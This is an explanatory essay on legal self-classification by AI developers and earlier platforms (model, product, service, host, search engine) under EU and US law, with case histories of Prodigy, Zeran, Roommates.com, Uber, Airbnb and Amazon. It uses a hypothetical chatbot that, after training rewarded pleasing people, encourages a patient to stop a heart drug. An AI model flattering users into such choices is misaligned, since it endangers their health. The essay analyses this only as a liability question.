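# Model, platform or product: how AI developers classify themselves and which duties follow

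## Why the category decides the duty

AI developers train AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. The laws that bind them mostly assign duties by category: the maker of a product, the supplier of a service, the host of other people's content, the search engine and, since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company has a category's duties only if it falls within that category. Developers therefore argue for some labels and against others in court filings, contracts, marketing and lobbying. Self-classification is a company's statement, in any of these places, of which legal category it or its offering belongs to.

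Each category combines a legal test with a set of consequences. Under EU law on online services, for example, a company is a host if it stores information that a user supplied and asked it to store. A host is not liable for that material as long as it does not know the material is illegal, but it must provide a way for people to report illegal material. A court or regulator applies the test to the facts, though the company shapes many of those facts by how it builds, describes and sells its technology.

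### The basic terms, through one invented company

Tarn is a fictional company that trains a language model. It sells businesses access through a programming interface, which lets their software send text to the model and receive answers. It also runs a public chatbot, Tarn Chat, on the same model. One customer, a pharmacy chain, has used the interface to build a medicines assistant for its own website.

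*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a trained network, consisting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that Tarn writes for its chatbot (the "system prompt") and the database of drug leaflets that the pharmacy's assistant consults are part of the system. A small set of extra trained weights that a customer attaches to adapt the model is part of the model. The paper's component table counts some trained safety filters as part of a model, but its discussion of EU law puts filters in the system.

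The EU AI Act draws a similar line between models and systems, but less precisely. Under *Recital 97*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission's official copy of *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. The article does not define "AI model" on its own.

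In liability law, a product is something a maker puts on the market, such as a kettle. A service is work or access that someone supplies, such as an accountant's advice. For decades it was unclear which of the two software was. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, makes software a product even when customers use it through the cloud. It does not cover services as such, or information, so an e-book that gives a wrong dosage is not a defective product. In the United States the question is open, and lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green advised in April 2026 that it is safest to treat AI as both.

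The category matters because it changes what an injured person has to prove. Under strict product liability, the maker of a kettle whose handle snaps off must pay for the burn however carefully it ran the factory. Under negligence, or liability for carelessness, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused the damage. An accountant who forgets a filing deadline is an ordinary example.

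Provider and deployer are two of the six roles that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Tarn is the provider of its model and of Tarn Chat. The pharmacy chain is the provider of the assistant because it put its own name on that system. In an example from the German law firm Heuking (2026), a bank that buys a credit-scoring system and uses it is a deployer. Tarn is upstream in the supply chain, and the pharmacy chain is downstream.

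An intermediary carries, stores or connects what other people supply, as a web host does with a customer's blog. A safe harbour is a rule that frees an intermediary from liability for that material, often on conditions. In the EU, the host of a defamatory blog is liable only if it learns that the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the American counterpart, Section 230, gives nearly absolute immunity.

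An alignment failure is a case in which a model behaves against its developer's or user's intentions because of what it learned. Suppose training rewarded Tarn's model for pleasing people, and the chatbot now encourages a patient who is thinking of stopping a heart drug. Tarn did not intend this, and the patient was not misusing the service, as a fraudster would by using it to write scam letters. Strict liability and negligence probably differ most here, because Tarn may have tested its model carefully and still missed the fault. In negligence, the patient would have to show that a careful developer would have found it. The European Parliament and Council took the opposite approach in a recital on products able to develop unexpected behaviour, whose manufacturer "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The recital covers products that keep learning after sale, so it applies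 less clearly to a model with fixed weights, though the ordinary rule on defects would still apply.

### How a company influences its category

The AI Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those that are regulated products or their safety components, or that serve a listed sensitive use. A system's intended purpose helps decide whether it is high-risk. According to the European Commission's copy of the Act, evidence of that purpose includes instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documents. If Tarn advertises its chatbot with a picture of a nurse working out a dose, the picture is evidence of the chatbot's intended purpose.

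Developers also change what they call their documentation. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the name "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues, who collected these examples, argue that a company that sells a model as part of a bundle still has a model provider's duties, because bundling does not change the model.

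How a service is designed usually matters more than how its developer describes it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on intermediaries, exempts a mere carrier of data from liability only if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content, according to the text from the Council of the European Union. The business model can also determine which duties apply. The Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but it does apply if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

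A contract binds only the people who sign it. Tarn can require the pharmacy chain to test the assistant, warn its customers and reimburse Tarn for any claims. But Product Law Perspective (2026), a site on product law, notes that under the new directive no contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person. A court will consider warnings as part of a product's presentation, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

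### One chatbot under five labels

Suppose a user in Lyon asks Tarn Chat whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot says she can, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Each row of the table applies EU law on the assumption that the label is accepted and that Tarn put the chatbot on the market after 9 December 2026, the date from which the new product rules apply.

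| Tarn's label | What Tarn owes, and to whom | What the injured user has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Model developer | To regulators: technical documentation. To businesses that build on the model: information they need to integrate it. | The AI Act gives her no claim for damages. She needs another law, for instance by proving that the model was a defective component and caused her injury. |
| (b) Maker of a product | To any person the product might injure: the safety that the public at large can expect. | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them. She need not prove carelessness. |
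| (c) Supplier of a service | To users, and perhaps others whom it could foresee harming: reasonable care, judged by a professional standard where one exists. | Under national law, that Tarn fell short of the required care and that this caused her damage. |
| (d) Host of other people's content | To anyone who reports illegal content: a working notice system. To the public: yearly reports on moderation. No general duty to monitor. | That Tarn falls outside the safe harbour, because it knew of illegal content, or of facts that made it apparent, and did not act quickly. Then a wrong under some other law. |
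| (e) Search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users | To the European Commission and the public: assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and independent audits. | Either a wrong under some other law, or that Tarn broke a duty in the Digital Services Act and that the breach caused her loss. |

The model developer's duties seem to offer a hospital patient little because they are owed to other parties. The annexes that EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists for providers of general-purpose models concern documentation, including documentation for companies that build on those models. But Tarn could still be liable under product law if it called itself a model developer. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished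 product.

Row (b) gives the user the shortest list of things to prove, the three that Chambers' *Defective by Design* sets out, though proving a defect in a technically complex product has never been easy. Tarn's best reply is probably that a wrong answer about painkillers is information, and information is not a product. Her lawyers would say that no author wrote the answer, that the software produced it by running, and that the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution". The recitals do not settle the point. The product label is also not always better for a claimant. If the chatbot had lost her money on a bad investment instead of harming her health, the directive would not help, because pure economic loss does not trigger liability under it.

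If Tarn is a service supplier, the claimant has to show fault, and the rules on fault differ between member states. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the claimant's burden with a presumption of causation and better access to evidence. It withdrew the proposal in early 2025, and IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* describes the result as a gap in the law.

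The host label fits the facts worst. The Digital Services Act defines a host as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, but Tarn's own model composed the answer. The label fits files that users upload better. Under the same Act, a search engine takes queries on any subject, searches in principle all websites and returns results in any format, which could include a chatbot that searches the web. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It is less clear what protection this label brings, because the Act counts search engines as intermediaries, but its liability exemptions cover carriers, caches and hosts and do not mention search engines by name.

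Tarn can be several of these things at once. When a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and offers that system to others, the EU AI Act applies the duties for both models and systems. The general principle, in Recital 83, is that an operator acting in several roles must meet the duties of all of them. The Digital Services Act also leaves EU law on consumer protection and product safety in force. So Tarn could, at the same time, owe documentation for its model, be liable for Tarn Chat as a defective product, act as a host for the files users upload and, with enough users, have to file risk assessments as a search engine.

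Dropping a label can therefore help or hurt a company less than it seems. If Tarn closed its chatbot and sold only access to the model, it would stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to give documentation to regulators and customers, and it would still be liable as the maker of a component if the model were defective. A host is not liable for what it does not know about, but it must run a complaints system through which it will eventually find out.

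### Thing, role and control

Disputes over labels tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether the thing is a model, a system, a product or a piece of information. The second is whether the company's role is that of provider or deployer, maker or host. The third is what the company controls, which could include the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the updates and the power to switch the service off.

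The company that controlled the cause of a harm can be different from the company that is liable for it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends a double dose. If the leaflet database was out of date, the pharmacy controlled the cause. If the leaflet was right and the model misstated it, Tarn controlled the cause, but the pharmacy is still the provider of the assistant and can be liable as its manufacturer. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, and a company that serves its model from its own computers can do that at any time.

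Sun and colleagues argue that distinguishing a model from a system is useful only where the distinction tracks a separable thing, a distinct actor and a distinct "locus of control". They illustrate this with a Chinese criminal case in which the defence and the court relied on different criteria. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. In their defence, the developers pointed to the model itself, arguing that it could already write sexual content and that the app merely exposed that ability. The court focused on what the developers controlled. They had changed the system prompts, configured the safety limits and designed the interaction, which the court took as evidence that they meant to elicit the content. The developers have appealed.

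Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, had more success with an argument about its product. It said its matching algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from its database of faces scraped from the web. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but not the algorithm, so the company could keep selling the algorithm there without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia held that the numerical face records were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, and the company lost those markets. Differences in privacy law explain much of that split, as the paper acknowledges, so the case is weak evidence that dividing a system into parts will protect a developer elsewhere.

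## 1996–2011: Websites as hosts of other people's words

The first online companies to fight over their legal category ran message boards. Under American defamation law, which courts had developed for print, they could be classed as publishers or distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a defamatory statement in its pages even if it did not know the statement was there. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement.

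In 1991 a court treated CompuServe, an early online service, like the bookshop. An outside contractor ran CompuServe's journalism forum, and CompuServe had no chance to review the offending publication before it went up. Its rival Prodigy lost in court four years later, after an unidentified user of Prodigy's finance board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had at least two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial court judge, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher.

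The ruling rested partly on Prodigy's deletion of some posts, which is the reason Quartz (2026) gives, and partly on its marketing. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service that controlled what appeared on its boards, and had likened itself to a newspaper. Under Prodigy's agreement with the "board leader" who policed the finance board, he was not the company's agent. Ain looked at who directed the leader's work and found that he was one, because "talismanic language does not determine an agency relationship".

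A service that screened out offensive posts was now liable for every libel it missed, while one that didn't review posts at all was fairly safe. Ain doubted that this would make companies give up moderation. He reasoned that families wanted a cleaner board and that customers would pay Prodigy enough to make up for the extra risk. Congress was less confident of this and changed the law within nine months.

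### Section 230

Under the central rule of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts may not treat a company that runs or uses an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of material from another "information content provider". A companion clause protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII* reprints Section 230.

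Section 230 defines an interactive computer service as, roughly, anything that gives many users access to a server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Both terms describe what a company does, whatever it calls itself. A newspaper's website is a content provider for its articles and only a service for its readers' comments. Because of the words "in part", a user and a website can both be responsible for the same text, and the website then has no immunity for it. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking in 2018. The definition of a content provider is unchanged in a 2026 copy of the statute, PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. The dispute over whether Section 230 covers AI-written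 text depends on that definition.

The first appeals court to interpret the section read it broadly. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an ad on an America Online (AOL) message board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The ad listed "Ken" as the contact, with the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. AOL promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for similar posts.

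In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 mentions only publishers, so a distributor with notice of a libel should still be liable. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that in defamation law everyone who helps spread a statement publishes it, so distributors are one kind of publisher. He added that a service that receives a complaint acts as a publisher because it has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

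The court also reasoned that if a complaint could make services liable, they would have to investigate each complaint and make a quick legal judgment. Because only leaving a post up would risk a lawsuit, they would delete posts on request, whether or not the posts were defamatory. They would also screen less, because screening would give them the knowledge that made them liable. Anyone who disliked a post could create grounds for a lawsuit simply by complaining.

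Critics thought the court had gone too far. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that Wilkinson found a free-speech purpose in a provision Congress wrote to encourage the screening of adult content. The statute gives the court some support, since its findings praise the internet as a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse". The objection that the court wrongly read "publisher" to include distributors is stronger, because Congress was responding to a ruling that turned on the difference between the two, and it named only publishers.

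Other courts still followed Wilkinson. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court overturned a lower court that had revived distributor liability. In *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy*, Ballon (2017) found that no precedential opinion had ever rejected Wilkinson's decision. The result was harsh for someone in Zeran's position. He could still have sued whoever wrote the posts, but nobody had identified that person, and AOL owed him nothing no matter how slowly it had acted.

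### When a website helps to write the content

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To use the site, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then select from menus what they would accept in a roommate by the same three criteria. Two fair-housing groups sued, arguing that the site broke housing discrimination laws. The company replied that its users had supplied the answers.

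In the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Judge Alex Kozinski set out what became known as the material contribution test. A website helps to develop unlawful content, and loses its immunity, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Three features of the site met the test:

- The questions were the company's own words, so no other content provider had supplied them.
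- The profiles were partly the company's work, because it required the answers and wrote the options.
- The search and email systems used those answers to hide listings from people whom a landlord had ruled out.

A box for "Additional Comments" did not meet the test, even though some users filled it with openly racist demands, worse than anything in the menus. The company had only invited them to describe themselves and published what they wrote. Kozinski also wrote that a general search engine is a neutral tool even if someone uses it to look for a "white roommate". He added that an editor who corrects spelling keeps the immunity, but one who cuts the word "not" from a sentence saying that a man did not steal something loses it, because the cut creates the libel.

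The vote was 8–3. The case then went back to the trial court, which had to decide whether the site had broken the housing law at all (Goldman, 2008, *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)*). The dissenters argued that the majority had confused immunity with liability, since nobody had yet shown that the questions were illegal. The later history of the case partly supports them. In 2012 the same court held, in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, that the housing laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate, so the company won despite having lost its immunity.

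### Europe's conditional exemption

Article 14 of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) created the hosting exemption, which a host loses if it learns of illegal material and does not act quickly. This condition is close to the liability on notice that Wilkinson had refused to read into American law.

Two trade mark cases tested how much a company could do with its customers' material and still count as a host. Google's AdWords let advertisers pay to show an advertisement when someone searched for a chosen keyword. Sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods chose Vuitton's trade marks together with words such as "copy". Google argued that it was hosting the advertisers' information, and Vuitton argued that the hosting exemption did not cover AdWords at all. The 1709 Blog (2010), a copyright law blog, reported that the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, would have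 denied Google the exemption because its relationship with advertisers meant it was not neutral.

The Court disagreed in March 2010. It held in *Google France* that a host's role must be neutral, meaning that its conduct is "merely technical, automatic and passive" and points to a lack of knowledge or control of the data. Google did not take an active role merely by charging for the service, setting the terms of payment and matching keywords to searches. Its part in writing the advertisements or choosing the keywords would be relevant, and the Court left the French courts to determine what that part was.

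In 2011 the Court clarified the exemption in L'Oréal's case against eBay, over sales on the auction site that infringed its trade marks. eBay could store listings, set the terms and take a percentage of each sale without losing the exemption. But if it helped a seller by "optimising the presentation" of an offer or by promoting it, its role was active and it lost the exemption for that offer. In the judgment, also on BAILII, the Court added that even a neutral operator is liable if it knew of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have recognised the illegality and failed to act quickly, even if it learned those facts through its own investigation. European hosts therefore had a milder version of Prodigy's problem, since a company that looked for fakes might become liable for the ones it found and left up.

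CMS's *L'Oreal v eBay*, a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as worrying for marketplaces and asks whether giving sellers templates or formatting tools would already be "active" assistance. A template resembles the menus on Roommates.com, but the American and European tests treat such help differently. Defamation makes a fairer comparison than trade marks, which Section 230 does not cover. Suppose a seller's listing on an auction site falsely accuses a rival of dealing in stolen goods, and the site puts the listing on its home page and ignores the rival's complaint. Under *Zeran* and *Roommates.com*, the site is probably immune because it added nothing to what makes the accusation defamatory. Under the eBay judgment, promoting the listing is enough to lose the exemption, and ignoring a precise complaint probably would be too.

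The Digital Services Act took over the hosting exemption in 2022 with nearly the same conditions, and its recitals keep the requirement of a neutral role. It also resolved the worry about voluntary searches by providing that a host does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal material in good faith. The Act places further duties on very large services, and these duties became important for chatbots in 2026.

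### "Platform" and the case for immunity

In October 2006 Google agreed to buy YouTube. YouTube's press releases had described it as a website, a service and a community, but a few months later it began to call itself a "distribution platform" as well. Gillespie (2010), in *The politics of 'platforms'*, argued that companies like YouTube favoured the word because it appealed to several audiences at once. YouTube offered users a place to speak, advertisers a "marketing platform" that would bring them customers, and record companies a way to reach fans. Google praised the internet as an "open platform" when it lobbied in Washington for net neutrality, the rule that networks should treat all traffic alike. When Google wanted to limit its liability, the same word suggested that it only carried what other people posted.

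YouTube did not treat all videos equally. It announced in 2008 that it would push sexually suggestive videos down its "Most Viewed" pages, and it gave copyright owners a tool, ContentID, for finding clips and demanding their removal. Gillespie concluded that such sites resembled traditional media more than they admitted, and that calling them platforms made their choices harder to see.

The quotations Gillespie collected show companies using the word "platform" with every audience, but do not prove that they chose it for that reason. According to Helmond and van der Vlist (2024), the computing industry was already using "platform" for a technical base in the late 1990s, so YouTube may simply have adopted the engineers' word. The evidence is weakest on liability, because Gillespie quotes press releases, blog posts and lobbying, but no court filing in which YouTube relied on the word. When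 the media company Viacom sued over pirated clips, YouTube relied on the American copyright safe harbour of 1998, which requires a host to act once it learns of an infringement. Viacom called YouTube a "distributor" in its filings. YouTube won twice in the trial court, and the companies settled in 2014.

Hosts also had less to gain from appearing neutral under Section 230 than under the other rules. Section 230 protects services that edit, so an American host facing a libel claim did not need to look passive. Hosts facing claims in Europe did, because the exemption there depended on a neutral role.

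Companies may have had selfish reasons for describing themselves as they did, but immunity could still have been good policy, depending on what hosts would have done without it. Copyright partly tests Wilkinson's prediction, because American hosts did risk liability if they ignored a copyright complaint. In December 2008 and January 2009, Warner Music sent thousands of removal notices to YouTube users. Some were for copies of its recordings, but others were for home videos with a song in the background and videos of musicians playing along to a record. This looks much like the deletion on request that Wilkinson feared. But YouTube had built ContentID partly to win the record companies as partners, so liability was not the only cause.

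Liability on notice did not put YouTube out of business, however, and Google and eBay operated in Europe under the directive's conditions. These were rich American companies with immunity at home from most other claims, so they are a poor guide to what a small start-up would have done. Hosts would also have kept some protection without any statute. CompuServe won its case five years before Section 230 existed. In *Section 230*, a report for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expected the First Amendment to block some claims if Congress repealed the section, though probably fewer than the section blocks now. There is good evidence that notice liability leads hosts to remove too much, but only weak evidence that it would have driven them out of business. This evidence better supports protecting a service like Prodigy, which moderated and missed something, than protecting one that leaves up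 a post after its victim has called to explain that it is a hoax.

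## 2013–2026: Uber, Airbnb and Amazon as mere connectors

In the 2010s, companies that arranged car rides, holiday lets and shopping borrowed the message boards' argument. They said that independent drivers, landlords and sellers supplied the rides, rooms and goods, and that the company only ran the software that connected them with customers. Each company hoped to avoid different duties. If Uber was not in the transport business, it needed no transport licence, and if its drivers worked for themselves, it owed them no minimum wage or paid holiday. Airbnb wanted to avoid needing a French estate agent's licence. Amazon wanted to avoid having to recall defective goods that other businesses sold on its site, or pay for injuries those goods caused.

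Courts mostly judged these claims by how much the company controlled. On that test, courts in California, the European Union and the United Kingdom rejected Uber's claim to be only a technology company, while Airbnb won in the EU. American courts split over Amazon, largely because some looked at who had owned the goods rather than at Amazon's control.

### Uber's drivers in California

In 2013 drivers sued Uber in federal court in California, claiming they were employees. Employees there have rights that contractors lack, such as the right to keep all their tips. Uber replied that it was a "technology company" and that its app was a "lead generation platform". In Uber's account, the drivers were its customers, who bought leads that might or might not turn into rides.

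The label was meant to avoid a presumption in California law that anyone who provides a service to a company is its employee. Once the presumption applies, the company has to prove otherwise. If the drivers were customers, they provided no service to Uber and the presumption would not apply.

Judge Edward Chen rejected Uber's argument that it was a technology company in *O'Connor et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2015). He wrote that Uber had described how its platform worked rather than what it sold, and that by the same logic John Deere would be a technology company because it uses robots to make lawn mowers. "Uber does not simply sell software; it sells rides," he wrote. Uber set the fares without asking the drivers, charged the passenger, kept about 20 per cent and earned nothing unless the ride took place. It also interviewed applicants and, according to an internal document,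 planned to regularly close the accounts of the bottom 5 per cent of drivers.

Uber's marketing counted against it, as Prodigy's had. It owned a trademark on "Everyone's Private Driver", and its chief executive had blogged about "rolling out a transportation system". The same post explained that the company had dropped the name UberCab because San Francisco had sent it a letter complaining that the name advertised a cab company.

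The technology label had worked at least once before, when a hearing officer at the California Labor Commission accepted it and rejected a claim by a driver who had no lawyer. Chen called the decision, which contained one paragraph of analysis, "plainly wrong".

At the second step, Uber had to show that the drivers were contractors rather than employees. The main question is whether the company has the right to control how the work is done, even if it does not use that right. The evidence conflicted. Drivers chose their own hours, used their own cars and had signed contracts saying that they were not employees. But Uber said in its handbook that it expected them to accept every request while on duty, and it could monitor every trip through passengers' ratings. Chen left the question to a jury, but the case never reached one. Appeals over arbitration clauses shrank the group of drivers who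 could sue together, and in 2019 Uber settled for $20 million without making anyone an employee. The case is therefore strong authority against the "technology company" label, though it carries little weight on what Uber owed its drivers.

### "Decisive influence" in Europe

A Barcelona taxi drivers' association sued Uber in 2014 for unfair competition, because neither Uber nor its non-professional drivers held the licences that taxis needed. The Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what kind of service Uber provided. EU law protects the freedom to operate across EU borders for an "information society service", roughly a paid service supplied online on request. Transport services don't have this protection, and each country can require licences for them.

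In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle separate from driving the passenger somewhere, and that an app that only connects them is an information society service. But without Uber's app, drivers would not have offered these rides and passengers would not have found them, and Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. The Court concluded that the app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport, and it therefore classified the whole as a transport service. This put Uber's whole service outside the directive, whereas the eBay ruling of 2011 had put a host's exemption at risk only for individual offers.

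Airbnb faced a similar complaint in France, where a tourism trade association accused it of acting as an estate agent without a licence. The Court applied the same test and reached the opposite result (*France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence*, 2019). The table compares the facts the Court relied on in the two cases.

| | Uber (2017) | Airbnb (2019) |
|---|---|---|
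| Price | Uber set at least the maximum fare and collected it. | Nothing indicated that Airbnb set or capped rents. It offered hosts a tool for estimating them. |
| Entry | Uber selected the drivers. | Airbnb had no decisive influence over which hosts or homes appeared. |
| Quality control | Uber had some control over the cars, the drivers and their conduct, and could exclude drivers. | Airbnb offered a listing format, liability insurance and payment handling, which the Court considered ancillary. |
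| Market without the app | These drivers would not have offered rides, and passengers would not have used them. | Hosts and guests had many other channels, some of them long-standing. |

Price and entry are the most persuasive of these facts, and the Court singled them out when explaining why Airbnb lacked decisive influence. Whether a market would exist without the app is a less reliable guide, because the answer depends on how broadly one defines the market. People in Barcelona could get a ride without Uber. The Court found the app indispensable because it looked only at rides from non-professional drivers, and with a market defined that narrowly, almost any new kind of service would depend on the app that introduced it.

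Airbnb's victory was also narrower than it looks. Van Acker (2020) points out in *C-390/18*, a commentary on the case, that nobody had asked the Court whether Airbnb was an estate agent under French law. France lost because it had never notified the European Commission of its licence requirement. The E-Commerce Directive requires this notice before one member state restricts an online service based in another. France could still regulate Airbnb as an online service, but it first had to follow a procedure that includes asking Ireland, the company's home state, to act.

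### Contract wording against working reality

Uber tried a more elaborate version of its argument in Britain. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed to be "workers", a category that includes some self-employed people and carries rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. Uber said its Dutch company supplied technology, its London company acted as the drivers' booking agent, and each ride was a contract between driver and passenger. Its standard agreement matched this account, describing the driver as "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services". After each trip the app also produced an invoice from driver to passenger, which the passenger never received.

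Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), found that the drivers had no written contract with Uber London, so the court had to infer the relationship from how the parties behaved. He also gave a broader reason for not starting from written terms, which would have applied even if such a contract had existed. The drivers were claiming rights that Parliament had created for people who have little say over their terms of work, so the court had to interpret a statute rather than a contract. Starting from terms that the employer had written would "accord Uber power to determine for itself" whether the law applied. The statutes also make void any term that tries to exclude them.

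Uber set the fares and imposed the contract terms. It hid a passenger's destination until pickup, so that drivers could not refuse unattractive trips, and after warnings it logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined three requests in a row. It told drivers and passengers as little as possible about each other, which stopped drivers from building up customers of their own. Unlike most online marketplaces, Uber did not let passengers use ratings to pick a better driver, and instead used them itself to decide which drivers to drop.

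Uber compared itself to hotel booking websites. Leggatt accepted that such sites also handle payments, charge a fee and settle complaints. But the hotel decides what to offer and at what price, and the site publishes ratings to help guests choose. He was deciding a different legal question, but his distinction is close to the one the Court of Justice had drawn between Uber and Airbnb.

Within a month Uber announced that it would treat its British drivers as workers. But it guaranteed the minimum wage only after a driver accepted a trip, although the court had upheld a finding that drivers were also working while logged in and waiting.

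### Proposition 22 and the Platform Work Directive

In California the companies changed the law. The state legislature had passed a stricter test in 2019, Assembly Bill 5, under which a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the work falls outside its usual business. Uber would have struggled to prove that about driving after Chen's finding that it sells rides.

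Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that California voters approved in November 2020 with about 59 per cent of the vote. It classes app-based drivers as contractors if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular request or stop them from working for rivals. In return, drivers get some benefits, including a guarantee of 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent on a job. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

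The EU moved in the opposite direction with its Platform Work Directive of 2024. When facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

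The Commission originally proposed that any two of five signs of control would trigger the directive's presumption of employment. The final text refers instead to national law and practice, with regard to the Court of Justice's rulings, so couriers for the same app could plausibly count as employees in one country but not in another.

### Amazon and other people's goods

Other businesses sell much of what is on Amazon's site. Some ship their own orders, while others use Fulfilled by Amazon, under which Amazon stores, packs and ships the goods (Claims Journal, *Agency Puts Onus on Amazon for Sale of Hazardous Third-Party Products*, 2024). When a defective product injures a customer, American law generally makes everyone who sold it strictly liable, including the shop. Amazon argued that it was not a seller of these third-party goods.

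The question matters most when the actual seller cannot be found. Heather Oberdorf, of Pennsylvania, bought a dog collar on Amazon from a business called The Furry Gang. The collar's ring broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find The Furry Gang. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. The majority reasoned that Amazon might be the only party an injured customer could reach, that it could remove unsafe sellers, and that it could recover the cost of injuries through its fees. The dissenting judge objected that Amazon had never owned or handled the collar. Weeks later, the full court vacated the ruling to rehear the case, but the parties settled before any court resolved the question.

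The panel held that Section 230 barred claims about warnings missing from the listing, but not claims about Amazon's own part in selling the collar. A similar distinction between other people's content and a company's own conduct later mattered in design claims against social media companies.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), where a laptop battery exploded and burned its buyer, a California appeals court reached the same result as the *Oberdorf* panel. Two other courts disagreed, in *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), where a headlamp had set fire to a house, and in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), where a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control.

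| Case | Who dispatched the goods | Could Amazon be strictly liable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Third Circuit, Pennsylvania law) | The Furry Gang | Yes, until the full court vacated the ruling | Amazon could police its sellers and spread the cost of injuries. |
| *Erie* (Fourth Circuit, Maryland law) | Amazon | No | A seller transfers ownership, and Amazon never owned the headlamp. |
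| *Bolger* (California Court of Appeal) | Amazon | Yes | Amazon was a vital link between the seller and the buyer. |
| *McMillan* (Texas Supreme Court) | Amazon | No | Amazon never held title to the remote control. |

The courts split over whether ownership matters more than a company's role in the sale. State statutes partly explain the split, but whether Amazon handled the goods does not, since it dispatched the products in both of the cases it won. An ownership rule is predictable and keeps parcel carriers from being liable for what is in the parcels. But Amazon decides by contract whether it takes ownership, so the rule lets it choose its own category, which Leggatt refused to let Uber do.

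In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees household goods, unanimously found that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items in its fulfilment programme and was responsible for recalling them. They included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon Sues CPSC Over Product Recall Liability* (2025) reports that Amazon had called itself a third-party logistics provider. Federal law exempts such providers only if they "solely" receive, hold or transport goods that they do not own. The agency replied that logistics was just one part of what Amazon did. It wrote, in a passage quoted by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, that Amazon "exerts extensive control" over these products, from payment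 to returns.

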